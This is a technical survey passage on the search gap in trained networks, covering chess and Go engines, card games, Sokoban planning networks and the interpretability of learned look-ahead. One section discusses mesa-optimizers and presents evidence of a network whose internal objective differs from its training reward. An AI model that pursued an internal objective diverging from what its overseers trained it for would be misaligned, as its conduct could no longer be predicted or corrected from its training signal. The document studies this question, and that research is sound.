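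*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models training as moving probability among a fixed set of solution strategies that all problems share. It proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any shift that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. Suppose strategy A solves 80% of problems, strategy B solves the other 20%, and the base model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@32 is practically 100%. Training the model to use A 95% of the time raises pass@1 to 77% and lowers pass@32 to 96%. The gap falls from 50 points to 19, partly because search has become worse. With three or more samples per problem, the base model solves more problems than the trained model.

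The theorem depends on its assumption about strategies. Liu also proves that if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, moving probability to it does no harm. Some real training runs seem closer to that case. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 samples, up from 85.7% before, and it was ahead at every smaller number of samples. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never did and missed only one that the starting model had solved. Liu's broader conclusion, that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", is hard to reconcile with this result unless the starting model would have caught up given far more than 256 samples.

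Base models tend to write longer and less focused answers than trained ones, and *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) points out that a tight length limit cuts off more of the base models' answers. Such a limit can make two pass@k curves cross when they otherwise wouldn't, or hide a real crossing.

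## Game networks measured with and without search

Researchers can measure the search gap more cleanly in board games than in language models, because the same network can play with and without search under the same rules and against the same opponents. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero each played both ways. The tournament also included the student network and the Stockfish setting that labelled its data.

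### Search gaps in one chess tournament

The student has 270 million parameters. Stockfish labeled the student's training data by spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move in about 530 million positions. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. The trained student takes about 0.06 seconds to choose a move, while Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds at the setting that produced the labels.

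AlphaZero and Leela each competed in three versions. The simplest played the policy network's top move. Another used the value network to score the position after each legal move and played the move with the best score. The full program ran a tree search of 400 simulations. Every pair of players played 400 games.

| Program | Policy network's top move | One move ahead | 400-simulation search | Search gap |
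|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | 566 |

By the Elo formula, AlphaZero with search has an expected score of about 98 points over 100 games against its own policy network. Leela with search would score about 96 against its own policy network, and Stockfish would score about 91 against its student.

Leela's policy network and the student are about equally strong, with ratings of 2292 and 2299 and a margin of error of about 15 points each. But Leela's network has a gap of 566 points and the student has a gap of 412, because Leela's search rates 147 points above the Stockfish setting that labelled the student's data. If a small gap were a sign of goal-directedness, the student would count as more goal-directed towards winning than Leela's network, although the two are about equally good at it.

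Looking just one move ahead closes 215 points of AlphaZero's 693-point gap and 126 points of Leela's 566-point gap. The student also scores every legal move before it chooses, so a fairer comparison is with the Leela version that looks one move ahead, which rates 119 points above the student.

### Pools and budgets

On the chess website Lichess, the student was rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against mostly other programs. Stockfish, its teacher, was rated 2713 there, also against mostly programs. That is 414 points above the student, almost the same lead as in the tournament. Comparing the student's rating against humans with Stockfish's tournament rating would instead put the student 184 points ahead.

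Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the student does better against humans. Humans tend to resign lost positions, so the student seldom has to finish a won game against them. Most people on the site rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who studied the student's games found that in most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder could explain the result. They described its style as aggressive, with sacrifices that set opponents difficult problems even when a precise reply refutes them. Search is good at finding such replies, so playing without it may be a bigger disadvantage in a tournament among programs than in games against humans.

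Fixing one player's rating as an anchor doesn't solve the problem. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) lists AlphaZero's policy network at 1620, apparently from an earlier version of the same tournament, while the later table lists it at 1777. Both list the student at 2299. The rating method fits all the results at once, so a change in the field can change the gap between two players' ratings even when the anchor is fixed. Miłosz and colleagues found a similar discrepancy among retrained versions of one Leela network. One version was rated half a point below the original in their tournament but scored 53% against it in 1,000 direct games.

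The gap also depends on how the search divides its time. The Stockfish setting that made the labels spends the same time on every legal move, including hopeless ones. When Stockfish can concentrate about the same total time on promising moves, its rating is 2935 instead of 2711, which widens the gap to 636 points for the same student. Using longer searches to make the labels doesn't necessarily produce a better student. In trials with a smaller network, giving Stockfish ten times as long for each label left the student's accuracy on chess puzzles about the same (83.3%, compared with 84.0%).

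A network playing without search can play its top move or draw a move at random according to its probabilities. Miłosz and colleagues tested two versions of the random method with the same Leela network. When the program sharpened the probabilities in positions where the result was nearly settled, it rated 361 points higher than when it used them unchanged. That difference is more than half the size of the search gaps in the table, and it comes only from how the program used the network's output. Reports of a search gap should therefore state how the network chose its moves, as well as how long the search ran.

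### Stronger networks and longer training

Newer networks play better in a single pass. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters to predict how a Leela search of 600 nodes per move distributed its choices. Playing its top move, the network rates 2374 on a scale that fixes the Stockfish-trained student at 2299, and it uses about 1/56 of the student's computation per move. In early experiments, the type of network guiding the search that produced the training data hardly mattered, which suggests that a student's strength depends more on how strong the search was than on the network inside it.

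Looking one move ahead raises the Chessformer network's rating by 92 points, to 2466, and takes roughly 20 times the computation. An earlier design by Monroe and Chalmers gained 38 points the same way, going from 2347 to 2385. The newer ratings have margins of more than 35 points, so the gain from looking ahead may not have grown between the two designs.

A better network can help more without search than with it. Monroe and colleagues compared the new network with an older Leela network of about the same size, which rated 2096 when it played its top move without search. The new network rated 278 points higher without search. When each network guided Leela's full search, the new one was a little over 100 points stronger. These two figures come from different contests, and frequent draws between strong programs may reduce the second. If they were on the same scale, the search gap would have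 shrunk by more than 150 points, presumably because search was already correcting many of the older network's mistakes.

The best-known search gap is much larger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, tested AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. It had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 with the network alone. Taken literally, the 2,130-point difference means the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the version with search. No one could check that in a direct match, so the estimate relies on results against players of intermediate strength.

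Without search, the network was still a very strong Go player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. This is easy to explain on the skill reading, because the network is good and five seconds of search make it far better. A defender of the goal reading would have to explain why a network that plays Go at this level has a gap three times that of AlphaZero's much weaker chess network. The two gaps come from different games and rating pools, so their ratio means little, which is also a reason not to rank networks in different games by their gaps.

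Longer training can take the place of search. Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs for Hex and found that computation in training and computation during play can be traded against each other while strength stays the same. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the programs' ratings rose with the logarithm of training computation C, at a rate that was the same for all board sizes:

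rating = k·log₁₀ C + constant.

Each tenfold increase in training then adds k points. If k were 400, a program with ten times as much training as its opponent would have an expected score of 0.91.

Equally strong programs can have different search gaps because more training can make up for less search. Suppose that one program trains for a week and examines 1,000 positions per move, while another trains for a month and reaches the same strength with 100. The second relies more on its network and probably has the smaller gap. The longer training might be sensible if the program will play millions of games, because training improves every later move, while a search improves only the current one.

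Jones also found that the playing strength achievable with a fixed amount of computation falls predictably as the board gets larger. A network with a modest gap on a small board may therefore have a larger gap on a bigger board simply because the problem is harder.

### When the search cannot see the cards

In chess, Go and Hex, both players see the whole position. Card games hide part of it, so a search has to rely on estimates of what the opponent holds, and the size of the gap depends partly on how accurate those estimates are.

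In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) studied Legends of Code and Magic, a two-player card game designed for AI competitions. Each player has a deck of 30 cards, and at the start of play there are about 2¹⁰¹ possibilities for the opponent's hand and future draws. Rubin trained a network to imitate the runner-up of a 2022 competition and tested it against the winner, ByteRL, which plays without search. In every game, both sides had the same deck.

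Playing its top move, the imitating network won 26.8% of its games against ByteRL. With search, the same network won 51.35% of 10,000 games, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.37% to 52.33%. On the Elo scale, the improvement is worth about 184 points. The search works in four steps:

1. It uses the network to propose complete plans for the current turn.
2. It deals the unseen cards at random, in up to 384 different ways.
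3. For each deal, it plays out the plan and one reply by the opponent, and the value network scores the result.
4. It carries out the plan with the best average score.

The search's win rate depended on the program's model of the opponent's deck. In separate tests without a time limit, the search won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL when it treated all available cards as equally likely, 56.6% when it estimated the deck from the runner-up's habits, and 59.6% when it was given the exact list. The network stayed the same, so the gap grew by about nine percentage points because the search had better information.

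The searching program's result against ByteRL was close, but ByteRL was easier to beat with an opponent trained for that purpose. Rubin trained new opponents specifically to beat each player. The one trained against ByteRL ended up winning about 90% of its games, while those trained against two versions of the searching program won only 62% and 69%. A gap measured against a single opponent can therefore miss much of what search contributes.

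Search can also make play worse. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, compared trained networks with a separate search in the card game Gin Rummy. They measured how often each beat a fixed, rule-based expert that the networks never trained against. The search dealt the unseen cards at random before each simulated playout. For comparison, another version could see the opponent's cards.

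| Player | Wins against the expert |
|---|---|
| Search with hidden cards, 10 playouts per move | 10% |
| Search with hidden cards, 120 playouts | 26% |
| Best trained network, no search | 34% |
| Search that sees the cards, 10 playouts | 41% |
| Search that sees the cards, 120 playouts | 85% |

When the search uses 120 playouts, the network's value gap is 51 percentage points against the search that sees the cards and −8 points against the search that can't see the cards. Three trained networks won 66–69% of their games against the search that can't see the cards when it used 60 playouts per move. These are not search gaps in the strict sense, because the search did not use the networks.

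Kelidari and colleagues attribute the weakness of the search to an error called strategy fusion. Suppose a player can end the round now with a 70% chance of winning, or wait and then discard one of two cards. One discard wins and the other loses, depending on the opponent's hand. In every imagined deal, the search has access to the opponent's hand and discards the right card, so it evaluates waiting as a certain win and chooses to wait. In the real game, the player has to guess which card to discard and wins only half the time. Averaging over more imagined deals doesn't remove the error.

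Rubin's search has the same theoretical flaw but works well, and Rubin's measurements suggest why. In Legends of Code and Magic, different deals that fit what a player knows usually have the same winner, and the number of possible deals falls quickly as the opponent plays cards, so the best plan seldom depends on the true deal. The game's structure may not be the whole explanation, because trained networks also guided Rubin's search but not the one in Gin Rummy.

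Kelidari and colleagues tested whether the 51-point gap arises because the network lacks information by training networks that received the opponent's hand as an extra input. These won 24.7% against the expert, compared with 25.5% for otherwise identical networks without it. Supplying the missing information therefore did not close the gap, though the researchers confirmed only that the input was correct, not that the networks used it. An oracle search is also an unfair standard for judging whether a player is trying to win, since nobody at the table could play that way.

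### Losing a won game

A network can also play almost as well as its teacher on every move and still lose games that the teacher would win. The Stockfish-trained student can do this when it switches between forced mates that its labels rate as equal. The same can happen before any forced mate has been found, because the labels sort winning chances into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide, so every move with a winning chance above 99.2% falls into the top bin.

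The formula that Ross and colleagues used adds up the loss from each decision, assuming that an expert takes over afterwards. If the student passes up a mate in three for a mate in five, the expert would still win, so the loss is zero, however many times the student does this. A loss appears only when a move gives up the win, and that loss is at least half a point.

Wandering makes the student more likely to throw away a win because it has to make more moves, and any of them could be a mistake. Suppose that each move in a winning position has a 0.5% chance of throwing the win away. A player who mates in three moves keeps the win 98.5% of the time, while one who wanders for 50 moves keeps it only 78% of the time. The average loss per move is tiny in both cases, so a test on single positions would barely distinguish the two players.

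A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. The student sees only the current board, so it can't tell whether a position has occurred before. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that sets a move's winning chance to 50% if it would cause a third repetition. This stops the student from completing the repetition itself, but it still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one. Leela and AlphaZero receive the game's history, so missing information may explain part of the difference in strength between them and the student.

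Sampling moves from the policy can also delay a win. Miłosz and colleagues describe an endgame in which White can checkmate at once with a rook. Leela's network correctly evaluates the position as won, but its policy gives a probability of 68.7% to the mating move and 26.6% to a check that does not mate. A program that plays the most probable move wins immediately, while one that samples from these probabilities misses the mate nearly a third of the time.

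These failures are a problem for any measure that averages the gap over separate states. Playing complete games is the most reliable way to tell whether small differences between moves matter.

### Closer copies and better players

How often a network agrees with Stockfish, its teacher, is an unreliable guide to how well it plays. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on three kinds of Stockfish label from a million games: the value of each legal move, the value of each position, or only the best move. The networks that predict values choose a move by comparing all the legal moves, while the one trained on best moves makes a single prediction.

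| Training labels | Agreement with Stockfish's move | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | 492 |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | 77.5% | 257 |
| Best move only | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 |

The two weaker networks differ by less than two percentage points in agreement but by 257 Elo points in strength. The network trained only on the best moves had no information about which other moves were nearly as good and which lost at once, so it probably makes worse mistakes when it doesn't choose its teacher's move. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would remove most of the difference.

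Closer imitation didn't reliably produce more wins in the other games either. In Legends of Code and Magic, Rubin found that larger networks predicted the teacher's moves better but didn't win more. In Go, Silver and colleagues trained a network to predict human experts' moves and compared it with AlphaGo Zero's network, using each to guide a search. The human-trained network was better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

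Puzzle scores can be similarly misleading. The student solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, but AlphaZero was 171 Elo points stronger in the chess tournament. Leela's policy network solved only 88.6% but was as strong as the student. A puzzle tests whether a player can find a winning sequence when there is one. On most moves in a real game there isn't one, and the player has to improve the position or avoid a mistake.

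### Training a search-copying network to win

If copying a search differs from winning without one, a network that learned by copying should improve when it trains on game results. Miłosz and colleagues tested this on a released Leela network that matches the one Monroe and colleagues rated at 2374. They argue that its original training differed from playing without search in two respects.

One difference is the training target, which is the share of visits the search gave each move. Suppose the search gave 52% of its visits to a winning move and 48% to a safer one. A perfect copy would keep both probabilities, so even a small error could put the wrong move on top. This matters little when a search follows, because the search will examine both moves, but a player without search just plays the top one. Consistent with this, in 71% of the puzzle positions where the network chose wrongly, the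 correct move was its second choice. There is also evidence that a smaller Leela network finds some winning moves partway through its computation and then overrides them.

The other difference is that a network playing alone reaches different positions from those in the search-guided training games, which is the problem DAgger addresses. Self-play without search removes both differences, because the network trains on the positions its own moves lead to and learns from whether those moves help it win.

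Miłosz and colleagues ran 1,024 games at a time for 2,000 training steps, or about two million moves in all. The network's value output v(s) estimates the expected score for the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After a move leads from position s to position s′, where the opponent is to move, the program calculates

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s).

If the player expected 0.50 before the move and the opponent expects 0.42 after it, then A = (1 − 0.42) − 0.50 = 0.08, and training makes the move more likely. When a move ends the game, the actual result replaces the estimate. The value output learns from the same games, so this method can still reinforce an error that the two outputs share.

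This kind of training can make a network play the same few moves over and over. Without a safeguard, one version put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence for the first four moves of the game, counting both sides. The researchers' preferred safeguard was a penalty proportional to KL(π_base ‖ π), where π_base is the original policy and π is the new one. This penalty rises steeply if the new policy gives almost no probability to a move that was fairly likely under the original.

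The best version rated only 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points above the original and scored 52% against it in 1,000 games. It was the best of several versions, each trained only once, so part of its lead may be luck. The other versions ranged from 5.8 points below the original to 16.2 above it. The researchers did not test any version with search, so it is unknown whether the search gap shrank or play with search improved as well.

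Copying the search may have already taught the network nearly everything about winning that it can use in a single pass. This would support the goal reading, since a network trained only to imitate would be close to one trained to win. But the experiment was short, and the penalty kept the new policy near the old one. The training mostly promoted moves that had narrowly missed being chosen. With the best-performing types of penalty, it recovered about 41% of the missed puzzle moves that the original network had given a probability above 0.3, and none of the 390 with a probability below 0.05. A longer run that explored more widely might have found larger improvements.

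In some positions, the network's value output identifies the best move but its policy does not choose it. Miłosz and colleagues show one where a queen sacrifice forces mate in three. The value output gives the position after the sacrifice a 100% expected score and no alternative more than 62%, but the policy ranks the sacrifice only third. Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness would count this kind of shortfall. Miłosz and colleagues chose the position as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. The 92 points that Monroe and colleagues gained by looking one move ahead are a rough indication of how much strength the value output can add. Looking ahead this way takes more computation, because the program has to run the network once for every legal move.

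For comparison, Miłosz and colleagues trained the same original network directly on puzzle solutions, also for 2,000 steps. They tested it on puzzles that were not in its training data:

| | Original network | Best version from self-play | Puzzle-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All puzzles solved | 93.85% | 94.72% | 96.80% |
| Hard puzzles solved | 60.01% | 62.21% | 67.95% |
| Elo relative to the original | 0 | +16.6 | −258.0 |

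Training on puzzles nearly halved the network's puzzle errors but made it far worse at playing full games of chess. In 1,000 games against the original network, the puzzle-trained one won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. The researchers attribute this to the difference between puzzles and the positions that arise in the network's own games. A player who has practised only on positions with a winning tactic may well look for one where none exists, and a failed sacrifice usually loses the game.

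The opposite training error produced an even worse player. One self-play version was rewarded so strongly for spreading its probability over many moves that it lost 933 of its 1,000 games against the original, though it still solved 83.1% of the standard 10,000 puzzles. Judged only on puzzles, the puzzle-trained network would have looked closest to perfect play and this one moderately good, but both lost most of their games to the network they started from.

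## What game networks compute inside

Win rates and ratings depend only on the moves a network plays, so they do not show whether it finds those moves by working through future positions, as a search does, or by matching the board to patterns that tend to go with good moves. On one influential definition, this difference determines whether a system is an optimizer.

### Structure or behavior

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search. Its designer did the optimizing. Similarly, training optimizes a network to play chess, and the network may or may not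 optimize anything itself when it plays. If it does, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the training algorithm. Its mesa-objective is the objective it searches by, which may differ from the one used in training.

The opposing view places goal-directedness in behavior, as Dennett's account and MacDermott and colleagues' measure do. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that an ideal observer would infer from a system's actions its behavioral objective. They note that even a brick has one, though it may be no more than "behave like this brick". They expect the behavioral objective to be more meaningful in a system that searches, since such a system selects its actions to serve an objective. But they present this as an assumption, and add that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives. Someone who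 holds the behavioral view can also explain the bottle cap without mentioning search, by pointing out that the cap has only one way of keeping the water in and does nothing else if that fails.

The amortization gap is a behavioral measure. The expected return of a policy satisfies

V_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)·[r(s,a) + γ·Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)·V_π(s′)],

where r(s,a) is the expected reward for action a and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. Nothing in the formula depends on how the network computes π(a|s). Two networks that give every action the same probability in every state therefore have the same return and the same value gap. The agreement gap and the gap index are equal too. A full search of noughts and crosses and a table of its moves are such a pair. The search is an optimizer under the structural definition and the table isn't, but no comparison of their moves could tell them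 apart.

Nobody could write such a table for chess, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favor networks that search. They picture training as a fixed budget of optimization, P, spread over N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a search routine of strength x into the network uses up f(x) of the budget, but the routine then works at full strength in every situation. The total for each situation is

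(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and a routine of strength 10 uses 200 of it. If there are 10 kinds of situation, each gets 90 with the routine and 100 without it. If there are 100 kinds, each gets 18 with the routine and 10 without it. On this model, a small gap across many positions is indirect evidence of internal search. But the model leaves out rules of thumb that apply to many situations, which could also produce a small gap.

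Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well on its own. Networks such as Leela's now play well on their own, so researchers have been able to examine their internal computations.

### Look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies one of Leela's policy networks, which has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between squares. This layout lets researchers study what the network stores on a particular square.

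They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook mates on h4. Counting each side's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing its activations on a single square, in a single layer, with those from the changed board. At layer 10, doing this on the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that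 were neither the changed square nor the destination of the first or third move, the most sensitive produced an average drop of only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, which would take a probability of 50% below 18%. The drop was usually larger than when the head's other 4,095 connections were all removed together. Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers took the heads that match the piece landing on the third move's destination and blocked them from carrying information away from that square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles.

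A simple probe identified the third move's destination from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The patching and ablation results show that the network also uses this information.

The evidence covers a narrow set of positions. Every puzzle has one winning line, which the network found. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square the player just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was 47%. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, which a search must do.

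Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested a chess network for look-ahead on 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the activations on the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if the choice between first moves depends partly on where each leads.

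Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, although probes identified them with low accuracy. The mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then struck elsewhere. It responded to this pattern both at moves one to three and later in the line, and its response was stronger if the line ended in checkmate. Probes could find the opponent's replies in the activations, but patching the squares of those replies had little effect unless one of the player's own moves went to the same square.

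A tree search would apply the same procedure to every type of position and give the opponent's replies as much weight as its own moves. Leela's network seems to have learned a more limited, reusable routine for following certain kinds of forcing line. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The experiments show that the network represents future moves and makes some comparison between lines, but they do not identify an objective inside the network that scores those lines, which the definition of Hubinger and colleagues requires.

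### Plans in Sokoban

The case for internal planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) networks, which learn the game from reward alone, without a search algorithm to imitate. Most of these studies use a version that runs its three layers three times before each move. This gives it nine layers of computation per move, fewer than the 15 in Leela's network, but it also keeps a memory from one move to the next, so it can keep working on the same plan.

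Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning: the network has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read, from the memory for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which resembles a standard method called bidirectional search. In some levels, the first route to appear looked natural but was blocked, and a longer one that worked then replaced it.

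To test whether the network acts on these plans, the researchers edited them. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and changed the network's memory to represent the long one. The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. Random changes of the same size had this effect in 28–34% of cases. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the targeted edits worked in 56–81% of cases and the random ones in 4–32%.

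These were simple, handmade levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits in difficult standard levels. Editing a box's planned direction changed its movement as intended 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The rates differed partly because the network tended to resist edits that would push a box into a dead end.

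Extra computation improves the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start of each level, the decoded plan got steadily better at predicting what the player would eventually do. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from this extra time only once probes could read its plans well. Taufeeque and colleagues report that six extra steps raise the success rate by 4.7%, but that the rate falls slightly again with more than 16. Much of the benefit came from avoiding hasty moves. When the network lacked the extra time it needed to solve a level, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

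The network also delays without being made to. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points per step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster than usual during them. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then followed the same path it had taken after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

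An agreement gap would count every step of such a circle as a mistake, since an optimal solver would never walk in one. But completing a level earns 10 points, and a four-step circle loses only 0.4. Ignoring discounting, the circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of completing the level by more than four percentage points. The network may therefore be using its limited computation well when it circles.

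The same group later worked out much of the mechanism. According to Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the network's memory has separate channels for the four directions. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The plan then develops as follows:

1. The input switches on a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
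2. Learned weights extend these into paths, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and add turns where a path cannot continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. Making the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let the network, which was trained only on 10-by-10 grids, solve a 40-by-40 level.

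Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one. They also found that its internal values differ from its training reward. The reward penalizes every step, but the strength of a path in the network's memory does not depend on the path's length. The network usually picks the shorter of two paths because the shorter one connects a box to a target first. They used this to make it take a longer path. If the gap were measured only on ordinary levels, the network would appear to be minimizing steps, although its path channels contain no penalty per step.

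Whether this counts as search depends on how explicit the objective has to be. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this, because they could not find a value for each plan. The later work shows that partial paths compete, and that targets strengthen some while obstacles weaken others, but it still shows no score for a complete plan. The network is therefore a plausible optimizer under the structural definition, though a less clear one than a program that adds up the value of each route.

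### Correct answers from many small rules

A network can also give correct answers without anything like a search or a general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They looked for the smallest set of components that could produce the answers, and found one that accounted for 96% of the performance of Meta's Llama 3 8B. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

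Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many such small increases can together single out one answer. Suppose other neurons raise the scores of numbers that end in 8 and numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number between 150 and 180 that fits both patterns is 158, the correct answer. An automatic test matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern, although it required only a 60% overlap between the arithmetic problems that activated a neuron and the problems that fitted the pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

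They identified the components using only sums that the model answered correctly. On those sums, the model has no agreement gap with a calculator, but it reaches its answers in a very different way. Arithmetic does not involve choosing actions to achieve an objective, so the result does not directly show how game networks work, but it shows that a network can answer accurately over a large range of inputs by combining many narrow rules. A small gap in chess could come from a similar collection of rules, and Leela's network probably uses many of them in positions that don't require following a forcing line.

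### Solutions that the last layers discard

Conversely, a network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of examples in the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They used the logit lens, which shows what a network would answer if it stopped partway through. For each layer, they switched off everything the later layers add and fed the result to the network's normal output for choosing moves.

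The unfinished policies were much weaker players. In a tournament, they were rated 1082 after eleven layers and 1670 after fourteen, compared with 2268 for the full fifteen. Yet some of them solved puzzles that the full network failed, including immediate checkmates. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same difficulty filters as the earlier work, they found 8,648 of them and 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

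About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, 77% start with a check and 78% start with a capture. In 68% of cases, the network played a quiet move instead. When the two resulting positions were compared, the network's own value output rated the one after the correct move higher 97% of the time.

Because the candidate move differs from layer to layer, some layers will have the right one by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In one mate-in-two, the cut reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with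 90% on solved puzzles. The causal effects were also somewhat smaller, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability. Look-ahead seems to work much as it does when the network finds the solution.

The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. To measure such preferences, they borrowed scores for features such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish. For each layer's policy, they calculated the average change in a score c:

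Σ_m π(m)·(c after move m − c before it).

Suppose one move improves king safety by 20 points and another reduces it by 40. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 changes king safety by +2 on average. If a later layer shifts the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average rises to +14. In Leela's network, the early and middle layers favored threats against the opponent, while the late layers gave increasing weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

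To test whether this shift causes the failures, Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activations, a technique called steering. They used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the activations that increased the emphasis on the opponent's threats, then pushed the next-to-last layer the opposite way. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the standard set of 10,000 puzzles, steering fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones, raising the score from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

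This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% may overstate its effect. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the standard puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than restore discarded solutions. Steering might also make the network worse at full games, as training on puzzles did for Miłosz and colleagues' network.

A network trained to copy a search might also discard a solution because the search would have discarded it too. Sandmann and colleagues ruled this out by running the search from Leela's training, with its original settings, on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, and the correct move had the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. In training, these visit shares would have been the network's target. The next-to-last layer was closer to that target than the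 final output was in 77.5% of the puzzles.

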